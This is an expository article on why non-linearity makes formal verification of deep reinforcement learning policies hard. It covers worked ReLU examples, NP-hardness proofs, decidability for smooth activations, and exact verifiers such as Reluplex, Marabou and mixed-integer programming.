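# Non-linearity in deep reinforcement learning policies and the tractability of formal analysis

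## What is being proved about a learned policy, and where does non-linearity enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. It learns a policy, a function that maps its state, or whatever it can observe of that state, to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. A good average score is often not enough to justify using such a policy. An engineer putting a learned controller into a car needs to know that it will never do a particular forbidden thing in any state it might encounter. Formal analysis, or verification, is the attempt to prove such statements mathematically. The main obstacle is that a neural network is a non-linear function, built by stacking many small non-linear steps, and nobody has a general way to bound such a function over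 infinitely many inputs without a lot of computation.

At each step, the agent observes a state, acts, and receives a new state and a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes a standard way to get a policy from these interactions. The agent learns the total future reward it can expect after taking each action in each state (the Q-value), then acts greedily, always taking the action with the largest Q-value. A table of Q-values works for a small problem, but Go has about 10^170 states and a robot's position is continuous, so a deep Q-network computes the values instead. The network takes a state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The policy is this network followed by an argmax, which selects the action with the largest Q-value.

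A continuous controller outputs the command itself, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, rather than choosing an action from a list. A further step often clips the command to the range that the machine accepts.

### Layers and activations

Both kinds of policy have the same internal structure. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes each hidden layer as two operations. The layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs x, z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. It then applies an activation function σ to each entry of z and passes the result to the next layer. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Another is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. The last layer has no activation function.

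A network small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses this wiring as the first part of a worked example about two-pixel images. The inputs x1 and x2 could equally be sensor readings, and y a motor command. If the motor tolerates commands up to 2.5, the property to prove is that y is at most 2.5 for every input in the square.

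Take the ReLUs away and y becomes (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which is 2x1. The hidden layer has vanished. This happens to every network without activations, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single matrix and a single constant, and a hundred layers collapse in the same way. (Strictly, such a map is linear plus a constant; "linear" covers both here.)

A single linear function can represent few useful behaviours. For example, a car should not brake for an obstacle 100 or 60 metres away, but should brake fully at 20 metres. A linear function of distance that is zero at 100 and 60 is zero everywhere, so it cannot produce this behaviour. One ReLU is enough, since for distance d in metres, ReLU(60 − d)/40 is 0 at 100 and 60 and 1 at 20.

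If a policy were linear, checking it would be routine. The largest value of c·x + d over a box with centre m and half-widths εᵢ is c·m + d + Σ|cᵢ|εᵢ, which gives 2 for 2x1 on the square. For other flat-sided input regions, finding the maximum is a linear program (optimising a linear function under linear constraints), which solvers handle efficiently even at large sizes.

With the ReLUs in place, the same maximisation contains constraints of the form h = max(0, z), which, as Everett notes, make the problem non-convex. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on the graph of ReLU, but their midpoint, (0, 0.5), does not. In a convex problem any local optimum is global, so a solver can keep improving its solution until no nearby point is better. Here, a solver that starts at x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0 and follows the slope stops immediately, because both neurons are off and y is zero at every nearby point,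 even though y reaches 2 elsewhere in the square.

### One decision or a whole trajectory

Policy verification addresses two different questions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes them as step-wise and multi-step verification, which form one axis of its taxonomy.

The step-wise question, or one-decision query, concerns a single pass through the network. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, is there any x in X for which f(x) lies in Y? If there is, that x is a counterexample. If there is none, the policy is safe on X in this sense. The survey's illustration is a robot whose network scores three actions: forward, left and right. X contains every sensor reading within some noise margin of "obstacle directly ahead", and Y contains every output in which forward scores at least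 as high as the other two. For the two-neuron network, X is the square and Y is everything above 2.5. (The letter Y is a trap in this literature. Landers and Doryab use it for the permitted outputs. Marzari and colleagues use it for the forbidden ones in their main definition and for the permitted ones in the robot example.)

A one-decision query leaves out the environment, so any off-the-shelf network verifier can run it, but it cannot show what the decision leads to. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. The car has not hit anything yet, and braking is a sensible decision, but no available action can prevent the collision. An earlier decision made it unavoidable, in a state that may have looked harmless.

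The closed-loop query therefore brings in the dynamics, the equations that give the next state from the current state and action. It asks whether any trajectory from a set of starting states can reach an unsafe state within some number of steps, the horizon. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step as

next(x) = x + δ · (F(x) + u(x) + ε)

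where u(x) is the network's command, F(x) is the system's own motion, δ is the length of the time step and ε is any disturbance from a permitted set. Because ε can vary, one state has many possible successors, and the analysis has to carry whole sets of states forward: X₀, X₁ and so on up to the horizon T. The system is safe if none of these sets touches the set of states to avoid. Akinwande and colleagues pair this with a demand for progress: every starting state must lead into a goal region at some step, whatever the disturbances. Without that demand a robot that never moved could pass. Kresse and colleagues add that a digital controller issues a command only every so often and holds it in between, so they also check the states that the system passes through between two commands.

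One can also run the closed-loop query backwards, from the unsafe set to the states that might lead into it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a forward computation checks whether the system is safe from one chosen set of starting states, whereas a backward one shows in general which starting states are safe.

Most research has addressed the easier question. The other axes in the taxonomy of Marzari and colleagues are whether a method is formal or probabilistic (proving a property for all inputs, or estimating how likely a violation is) and how strong its guarantee is. Only three of the methods in their table are multi-step, and only one of those is formal. The table somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because it lists NNV 2.0 as step-wise, while Kresse and colleagues cite the same tool for closed-loop analysis.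 Still, the survey describes step-wise tools as the most mature class and reports that multi-step verification has no standardised benchmarks. It also describes enumeration, a more demanding version of the one-decision query whose answer is the complete set of inputs in X that lead to an unsafe output. That set is more useful than a yes or no to someone who wants to repair a policy.

### Why testing does not settle either question

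An alternative to proof is to test the policy by running it many times. Industry relies heavily on testing because it scales, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, but it cannot give a formal guarantee. A single bad run settles a query by providing a counterexample, but the query stays open however many runs succeed. Manganaris and colleagues call the deliberate search for bad runs falsification, and point out that it needs fewer assumptions about the system than verification does.

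A network can pass many random tests and still violate the property, as a small change to the two-neuron network shows. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), and feed it into y with weight 100. The output at the corner (1, 1) is now 3, so the property is false. But the new neuron is active only in a triangle at that corner, which covers one part in 80,000 of the square, and the output is unchanged everywhere else. Ten thousand uniformly random tests would miss the triangle about 88% of the time. Networks with thousands of neurons can have far more regions like this one. In closed loop, each simulation follows just one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, and Everett cautions that sampled trajectories can miss states the system can reach.

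### The exact range of the two-neuron network

A proof has to use the structure of the network. In the original network, without the third neuron, h1 switches on or off at the line x1 + x2 = 0, and h2 at the line x1 − x2 = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles. Within each triangle, the activation pattern (which neurons are on and which are off) stays the same, so y is linear.

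| Triangle | Neurons on | y | Range of y there |
|---|---|---|---|
| right: x1 ≥ \|x2\| | h1 and h2 | 2x1 | 0 to 2 |
| top: x2 ≥ \|x1\| | h1 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| bottom: −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | h2 | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| left: −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | none | 0 | 0 |

A linear function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, and the four triangles have only five distinct corners. y is 0 at the centre of the square, 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Since y is continuous, it also takes every value in between, so its exact range is [0, 2] and the property holds with a margin of 0.5. These five evaluations are enough for a proof only because the square was first divided into triangles on which y is linear. Random evaluations alone could not prove the property, however many were made.

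Both neurons here are unstable, meaning each is on for some inputs in the square and off for others, because their pre-activations (the weighted sums before the ReLU) range from −2 to 2. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. The two here give four patterns, and n can give as many as 2ⁿ. Landers and Doryab connect this growth with the NP-hardness of exact verification.

The interval [0, 2] is the network's reachable set, meaning all outputs that can occur for inputs in X. For larger networks, a verifier often computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. DeepPoly, introduced by Singh and colleagues, gives [0, 3] for y. This interval is correct because it contains every real output, but it cannot show that y stays within the limit of 2.5, since the method cannot determine whether values between 2.5 and 3 occur. It would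 have been enough for a limit of 3. Closed-loop analysis has the same limitation. Kresse and colleagues count a controller as certified safe when the over-approximated set of reachable states does not overlap the unsafe set, but they state that a controller that fails this test may still be safe.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Working through the four triangles is both sound and complete. A verifier that used only DeepPoly's interval would be sound but incomplete, because it could only answer "unknown" for the limit of 2.5. A program that declared a network safe after it passed ten thousand random tests would be unsound, as the network with the third neuron shows.

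### Action choice and dynamics

In the two-neuron network, the activations are the only source of non-linearity. When a policy acts in an environment, there are usually other sources, which need to be treated separately because they would remain even if the network were linear.

One source of non-linearity is the choice of action. Argmax is discontinuous, so a tiny change in two nearly equal Q-values can switch a robot from left to right. This adds little difficulty when analyzing a single decision. "Forward wins" means that forward's score is at least as large as each of the other scores, which is a set of linear inequalities, so with a linear network one would solve one linear program per forbidden action. Clipping is also easy to handle. Limiting a command u to the range from a to b is the same as computing a + ReLU(u − a) − ReLU(u − b), so Everett handles control limits by adding two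 ReLUs to the end of the network. A clip at 2.5 would make the property of the two-neuron network true by construction, but the properties worth proving tend to relate the action to the state, such as "not forward when an obstacle is ahead". The choice of action makes analysis harder over many steps, because three actions at each of ten steps allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences, and each may lead to a different state.

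The dynamics can also be non-linear. If both the dynamics, Ax + Bu, and the policy, u = Kx, are linear, the next state is (A + BK)x, and T steps combine into one matrix just as the layers did. The closed-loop query again reduces to linear programs, provided that flat-sided regions describe the starting and unsafe states. Replacing K with a ReLU network makes each step piecewise linear.

Many machines have non-linear dynamics. In a short time δ, a car with speed v and heading θ moves along the first axis by δ·v·cos θ, a product of one variable with the cosine of another. The closed loop is therefore non-linear even when the steering policy is linear. With a neural policy, as Akinwande and colleagues put it, the analysis must account for non-linearity in the network and the dynamics at once. A ReLU or an argmax divides the inputs into finitely many regions with a linear rule in each. Neither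 v·cos θ nor tanh can be divided this way, so there is no finite list of triangles to check for them.

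## How hard is it to answer one question about the network exactly?

The two-neuron network had four cases to check. A policy with 50 ReLU neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ activation patterns, about 10¹⁵, and checking that many at a million per second would take more than 35 years. Such counts are only loosely related to the real reason exact verification is hard, though they are the usual explanation. Many patterns never occur, and a problem with a huge number of cases can still be easy.

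### Counting the linear regions

As in the two-neuron network, each neuron in a single hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line when there are two inputs. If we add the lines one at a time, the kth line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points. These points cut it into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Fifty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions, so nearly all of the 10¹⁵ patterns correspond to no input.

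For n neurons and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) takes the resulting bound, of order nᵈ, from Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 work on how hyperplanes divide space. The maximum grows quickly with d. Fifty neurons can produce about 13 billion regions on ten inputs and all 2⁵⁰ on fifty inputs.

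Adding layers can multiply the number of regions. Inside one region of the first layer, the pre-activations of the second layer are linear in the inputs, so the second layer divides that region again along flat boundaries. Two hidden layers of 50 neurons on two inputs give at most 1,276², or about 1.6 million regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general count of order n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each. It also gives an algorithm based on this count, which lists the regions layer by layer and solves a linear program in each.

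A large count shows that this algorithm is slow, but not that every algorithm is, although surveys often infer the second from the first (Landers and Doryab do). A cube in 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰ corners, and a linear function on it is largest at one of them, yet linear programming finds that corner without checking the rest.

Some questions of this kind are easy for ReLU networks too. To find the smallest output of the two-neuron network, we can replace each h = max(0, z) with the two inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, then minimise y = h1 + h2 with a linear program. Since both neurons have positive output weights, minimising y lowers each h until it equals the ReLU value, and we don't need to consider activation patterns. The same method would work for a million neurons with positive output weights. It fails for the largest output, because the inequalities put no upper limit on h.

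A less obvious example is injectivity, the question of whether a ReLU layer always sends different inputs to different outputs. The direct method examines every region, up to mᵈ of them for m neurons and d inputs. In the 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues instead search for a region in which the active neurons carry too little information to recover the input. They show that each step of the search needs to consider at most d + 1 neurons as the next active one, so the search takes about (d + 1)ᵈ steps, times a polynomial factor. Leaving out that factor, this reduces 10³⁰ to about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for 1,000 neurons and ten inputs.

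### Why a violation has a short certificate

Complexity theory defines hardness more strictly. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP includes thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists. A problem is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard.

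The one-decision query considered here uses linear inequalities to describe both the inputs X and the unsafe outputs Y. Katz and colleagues claimed in their 2017 paper introducing the Reluplex verifier that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) saw no reason to doubt the claim, but they found a flaw in each half of the proof and repaired both.

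Membership in NP looks trivial at first. The certificate is the violating input: run the network on it and look at the output. But inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on how many digits a violating input might need. If the only violations had exponentially many digits, merely reading the certificate would take too long. Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, with one bit for each ReLU that records whether it is on or off. Each bit turns a ReLU equation into linear constraints:

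- on: z ≥ 0 and h = z
- off: z ≤ 0 and h = 0

The remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For the limit of 2.5 on the two-neuron network, the guess "both on" requires 2x1 ≥ 2.5, which is impossible because x1 ≤ 1. The other three guesses also fail.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), a longer article, extends this argument to every piecewise linear activation function and fills the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits. So if a violating input exists, one with polynomially many digits exists too, and the certificate of Katz and colleagues was adequate after all.

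The repair also shows that the query takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs and purely linear neurons the network has. With k ReLUs there are 2ᵏ guesses, each checked with one linear program, so ten ReLUs mean 1,024 linear programs. Only unstable ReLUs need a guess, so stable ones do not add to the exponent.

Violations have short certificates, but an engineer usually hopes to show that no input violates the property. That claim belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, then in any proof format, some safe networks have no safety proof of polynomial length.

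### Writing a logical formula as a network

To show that the query is NP-hard, one translates a standard NP-hard problem into it. Sälzer and Lange, like Katz and colleagues, use 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins three items with "or", where an item is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes all the clauses true at once. The network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and small sub-networks, or gadgets, reproduce the logic:

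- not(p) = 1 − p
- or(p, q, r) = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)
- and(p₁, …, pₘ) = p₁ + … + pₘ

For example, the gadgets for the clause "A or not B or C", with inputs a, b and c, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which simplifies to 1 − ReLU(b − a − c). The clause is false only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and the output is then 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. For the other seven assignments, b − a − c is zero or negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the output is 1. The "and" gadget adds the outputs for all m clauses, so the total is m exactly when every clause is true.

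This works when the inputs are 0 or 1, but the network also accepts every value in between. The clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" cannot both be true, but at a = 0.5 each "or" gadget gives 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1, and the total is 2, as if both were true. An input specification cannot exclude 0.5, because any set of linear inequalities that allows both 0 and 1 also allows every number between them. The network therefore needs another gadget, "bool", to detect inputs between 0 and 1.

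The second flaw in the 2017 proof was in this gadget. Katz and colleagues picked a small number ε and used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1). They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0 and ε only when x is within ε of 0 or of 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are zero, so 0.5 passes. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes, for any ε up to 1/2, and the gadget excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

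bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at 0 and 1. At 0.5 it is −1/2. If the output specification requires every bool gadget to give zero and the clauses to total m, a suitable input exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Katz and colleagues also corrected their gadget, in a slightly different way, in an extended version of their paper, but that version still lacked the bound on digits.

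### Small networks and small regions

This construction uses several layers and one output for each variable. Sälzer and Lange compress it into one hidden layer and one output. For the clause "A or not B or C" the whole network is

y = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| + |c − 1/2| − ReLU(b − a − c)

where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. For inputs between 0 and 1, each absolute value is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only at 0 or 1, while the last term can only reduce the total. So y reaches 3/2 exactly when all three inputs are 0 or 1 and the clause is true. At (1, 1, 0) it is 3/2, and at (0, 1, 0) it is 1/2. For the contradictory pair of clauses, the network is |a − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − 3a) − ReLU(3a − 2), which never exceeds 1/6 and so misses its target of 1/2.

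A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs. The resulting query is whether a single output can reach a threshold when the inputs lie in a box, which is the same form as the motor limit in the two-neuron example. So the hardness does not depend on depth or on a complicated property. It does not depend on finely tuned weights either, since Sälzer and Lange also prove it for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

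A single threshold is also more general than it looks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show how to turn any logical combination of linear conditions into one threshold by adding a few neurons per condition. For the robot that scores forward, left and right, "forward wins" becomes

−ReLU(left − forward) − ReLU(right − forward) ≥ 0

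because the left-hand side is zero if forward scores at least as high as both alternatives and negative otherwise.

In the 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues prove that the query stays hard in the worst case even in a tiny region, such as a small noise margin around one sensor reading. They start from an NP-complete problem about a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights. The problem is to decide whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Their network has one input per node and adds up w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j. Setting the inputs of one group to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the total for that split.

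The network has no biases, so dividing all the inputs by 1,000 divides the output by 1,000 and leaves its sign unchanged. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding suitable biases makes the same true around any other point. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for every fixed input region that contains a ball, however small.

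### Few inputs, many layers

These translations need one input per variable or per node, but many control policies have only a few inputs. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the policy's only inputs are position and speed. For any fixed number of inputs and layers, listing the regions takes polynomial time, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. With one hidden layer of n = 1,000 neurons, nᵈ is a million for d = 2 inputs and 10³⁰ for d = 10.

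Parameterised complexity studies whether an algorithm can remove d from the exponent, so that the running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. The injectivity algorithm achieves this. For verification, the question was open until Froese and colleagues showed in the 2025 paper that no algorithm can do so if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This widely used conjecture states that solving 3SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. It implies that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d, so every algorithm does little better than listing the regions on some networks.

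The proof encodes many choices in each input. It starts from the problem of finding, in a graph whose nodes have k colours, one node of each colour such that all k are neighbours of one another. Each colour gets one input, and each node of that colour gets its own whole number. The network adds a narrow spike of height 1 wherever an input equals one of its node numbers, and another wherever two inputs sum to the total for a pair of neighbouring nodes. The numbers come from a set in which no two pairs have the same sum, so a pair of nodes that are not neighbours never produces the second kind of spike. With three colours, there are at most three spikes of each kind at any point, and the output reaches 6 only if the graph contains the three nodes. Three inputs are therefore enough for a graph of any size.

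Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. The digits of that input can encode many choices, and successive layers can extract the digits before the last layers evaluate a formula on them.

For the same one-input networks, the number of regions does not determine how hard a question is to answer. Two evaluations are enough to tell whether the output takes every real value, however many regions the network has. The test removes the biases, evaluates the resulting network at 1 and at −1, and checks whether the two results have opposite signs.

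A rough answer is not always easier to compute either. In the same paper, Froese and colleagues prove that estimating a ReLU network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Such an estimate would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a tiny positive one.

### Sigmoid, tanh and an open problem of Tarski's

A ReLU query is at worst slow, since the list of patterns is finite. A tanh neuron has no phases to guess. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations. They ask whether such an algorithm can exist at all, that is, whether the problem is decidable. (For ReLU policies this doubt arises only when the policy acts over unlimited time.)

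They connect the matter to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, if the statement is built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical words. He asked whether an algorithm still exists when the statements can also contain the exponential function, and the problem has been open since the 1950s.

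An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks. A sigmoid neuron computes y = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which is equivalent to y·(eˣ + 1) = eˣ, and tanh has a similar equation, so a query about the network is a statement of the kind Tarski asked about. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had already used this step in *Verisig* to conclude that sigmoid verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

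The other direction has to show that a verifier for smooth networks would solve Tarski's problem. Tarski's statements multiply variables together, whereas a network multiplies only by constants, so Isac and colleagues build multiplication out of logarithms. If a query forces a sigmoid neuron and a tanh neuron to output the same number x, between 0 and 1, their inputs must be ln(x/(1 − x)) and ½·ln((1 + x)/(1 − x)). Subtracting twice the second input from the first and adding ln(1 + x) leaves ln x. Logarithms then give products, because ln a + ln b = ln(ab). Products and logarithms are enough to express the function e^(1/(1+x²)), and Macintyre and Wilkie had proved that an algorithm for statements with this function would solve Tarski's problem.

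The term ln(1 + x) comes from a rarer activation, NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may mix sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU. For a policy with tanh neurons alone, only the first direction is established, so verifying it is no harder than Tarski's problem and could be easier. Isac and colleagues note this and list removing NLReLU as future work.

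Ivanov and colleagues have an unconditional result for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. It requires e^x to be rational whenever x is a bias or a suitably scaled endpoint of an input interval. They call such assumptions mild, but finite-precision biases are rational, and e^q is irrational for every rational q except zero. An ordinary network would therefore need small adjustments before it satisfied them.

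All this difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 2.5, and the true maximum is exactly 2.5. Even calculating that maximum to a thousand digits would not show whether it is slightly below the limit. If the verifier is allowed an error of up to ε in the maximum, the question becomes decidable again. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this version is NP-complete for every Lipschitz-continuous activation, meaning one whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU are all Lipschitz-continuous.

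The tolerance helps because nearby inputs have nearby outputs, so an input rounded to a limited number of digits is a good enough certificate. A computer can check it by evaluating each tanh to limited precision. There are still exponentially many rounded inputs to choose from, so the problem remains NP-hard. In practice, a tolerance leaves few policies undecided. With ε = 0.01, a computed maximum of 2.48 proves that the policy stays within the limit of 2.5, and only policies that come within about 0.02 of the limit can stay undecided.

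### Quantised networks

Treating weights and neuron values as real numbers is an idealisation. A quantised network stores them as integers of a few bits, which saves memory and energy on small devices. It has finitely many possible inputs, so trying them all would settle any query, and Tarski's problem does not arise. But there can be far too many inputs to try. Ten inputs of 8 bits each have 2⁸⁰ combinations, about 10²⁴.

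The complexity can even increase. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the properties are bit-vector specifications, which describe numbers as strings of bits and allow operations on those strings. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The increase must come from the specification language, because if the word length is fixed and a program can check the property quickly, a violating input is again a short certificate and the query stays in NP.

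### What worst-case hardness means for a trained policy

These theorems describe how the effort must grow over a whole family of networks, not how hard any particular trained network is to verify. The hard members of the family have weights that encode a formula or a graph, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce such weights. Sälzer and Lange argue that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness, and they do meet the ones listed, such as a single hidden layer and three different weight values. But a network can meet all of these requirements and still be easy to verify, for instance because nearly every neuron is stable over the inputs in question.

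Ivanov and colleagues trained sigmoid networks of increasing size on Mountain Car and timed two ways of computing their output ranges. The first replaced each sigmoid with linear pieces and used a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which have linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Its running time grew exponentially with depth. The second, their own method, rewrites the network as a system of differential equations. It was slower on small networks, but at a similar level of approximation its running time grew only linearly with depth. Exponential growth can therefore occur on trained policies, but in this experiment it depended on the method as well as the network.

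The theorems imply that no exact verifier is fast on every ReLU policy, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. Any exact tool will therefore run out of time on some policies of moderate size, and which ones cannot be predicted from the number of neurons alone.

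## How do exact methods use the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear?

Once we fix which neurons are on, a ReLU network is linear, and a linear program settles the query. Exact verifiers rely on this fact. They put off the on/off choices for as long as possible and try to rule out many activation patterns at once instead of trying each one.

### Constraint solving: Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built such a verifier, *Reluplex*, by extending the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value that satisfies the equations. Some values may lie outside their bounds, and the algorithm repairs these one at a time. Each repair also changes other variables in the same equations, which may then need repairs too. The search succeeds when every variable is within its bounds. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable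 can change within its own bounds to correct it, there is no solution.

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, the pre-activation z and the output h, and treats a violation of h = max(0, z) as one more thing to repair. Suppose we want to know whether y can reach 1.5 in the two-neuron network, where z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = h1 + h2. All values start at zero, and one possible run is:

1. y is too small. Raising h1 to 1.5 brings y to 1.5.
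2. h1 is now 1.5 while z1 is 0. Raising z1 to 1.5 repairs the neuron, and x1 rises to 1.5 with it.
3. x1 is above its limit of 1. Lowering it to 1 and raising x2 to 0.5 keeps z1 at 1.5.
4. z2 is now 0.5 while h2 is 0. Raising h2 to 0.5 repairs the second neuron and brings y to 2.

All the constraints now hold, so the input (1, 0.5) is a solution. The algorithm found it without having to assume that any neuron was on or off.

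No input brings y to 2.5, so for that query the repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and, after the fifth, splits on that neuron, trying "off" and "on" as separate cases. With the first neuron off, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so this case fails whether the second neuron is on or off. With the first neuron on, Reluplex splits on the second neuron as well. If the second neuron is on, y is 2x1, and if it is off, y is h1. Neither can exceed 2, which completes the proof with three cases covering all four on/off patterns.

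The savings are larger in bigger networks. After a split, the algorithm recomputes the bounds of the other neurons, and many of them become stable. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often fixed all the rest. When a case fails, the algorithm also looks for the split that caused the failure. If the fifth of eight nested splits led to the contradiction, it can drop the last three without trying their alternatives.

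General-purpose solvers lacked these shortcuts. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries about aircraft networks to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, and to four SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. With four hours per query, Gurobi solved three, two of the SMT solvers solved two each, and the other two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Every query had a solution, so the comparison tested finding an input rather than proving that none exists.

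### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

The Marabou verifier began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes a version that by default replaces the Reluplex repairs with a method called DeepSoI. DeepSoI adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLU equations and searches for values that bring this total to zero. When it has to split into cases, it picks the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also propagates linear bounds through the network each time the search reaches a new case. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263.

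These methods treat ReLUs exactly, but their arithmetic may not be exact. Reluplex used floating-point numbers and monitored the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Marabou 2.0 can write a proof for a separate program to check. For each failed case, the proof contains a combination of the linear equations that contradicts the variables' bounds. In the "both on" case above, the equations add up to y = 2x1, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5 and x1 ≤ 1. Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 aircraft benchmarks. Its own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the 1.46 million failed cases in these proofs and left the rest to an SMT solver.

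Marabou came second in the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. It is not among the seven tools ranked by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, also uses constraint solving. It records which combination of on/off choices made a case fail so that it can skip that combination later. Wu and colleagues were adding the same mechanism to Marabou.

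### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) turns the on/off choice into a variable. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. We add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z, and z cannot be negative because h is not. The third constraint then only requires h ≤ u, which is already true. If a = 0, the third constraint forces h to be 0, and the second forces z ≤ 0. The last constraint then only requires h ≤ z − l, which is also already true. Sälzer and Lange point out that this encoding needs finite bounds for every neuron, and that these bounds are certain to exist only if the property limits every input.

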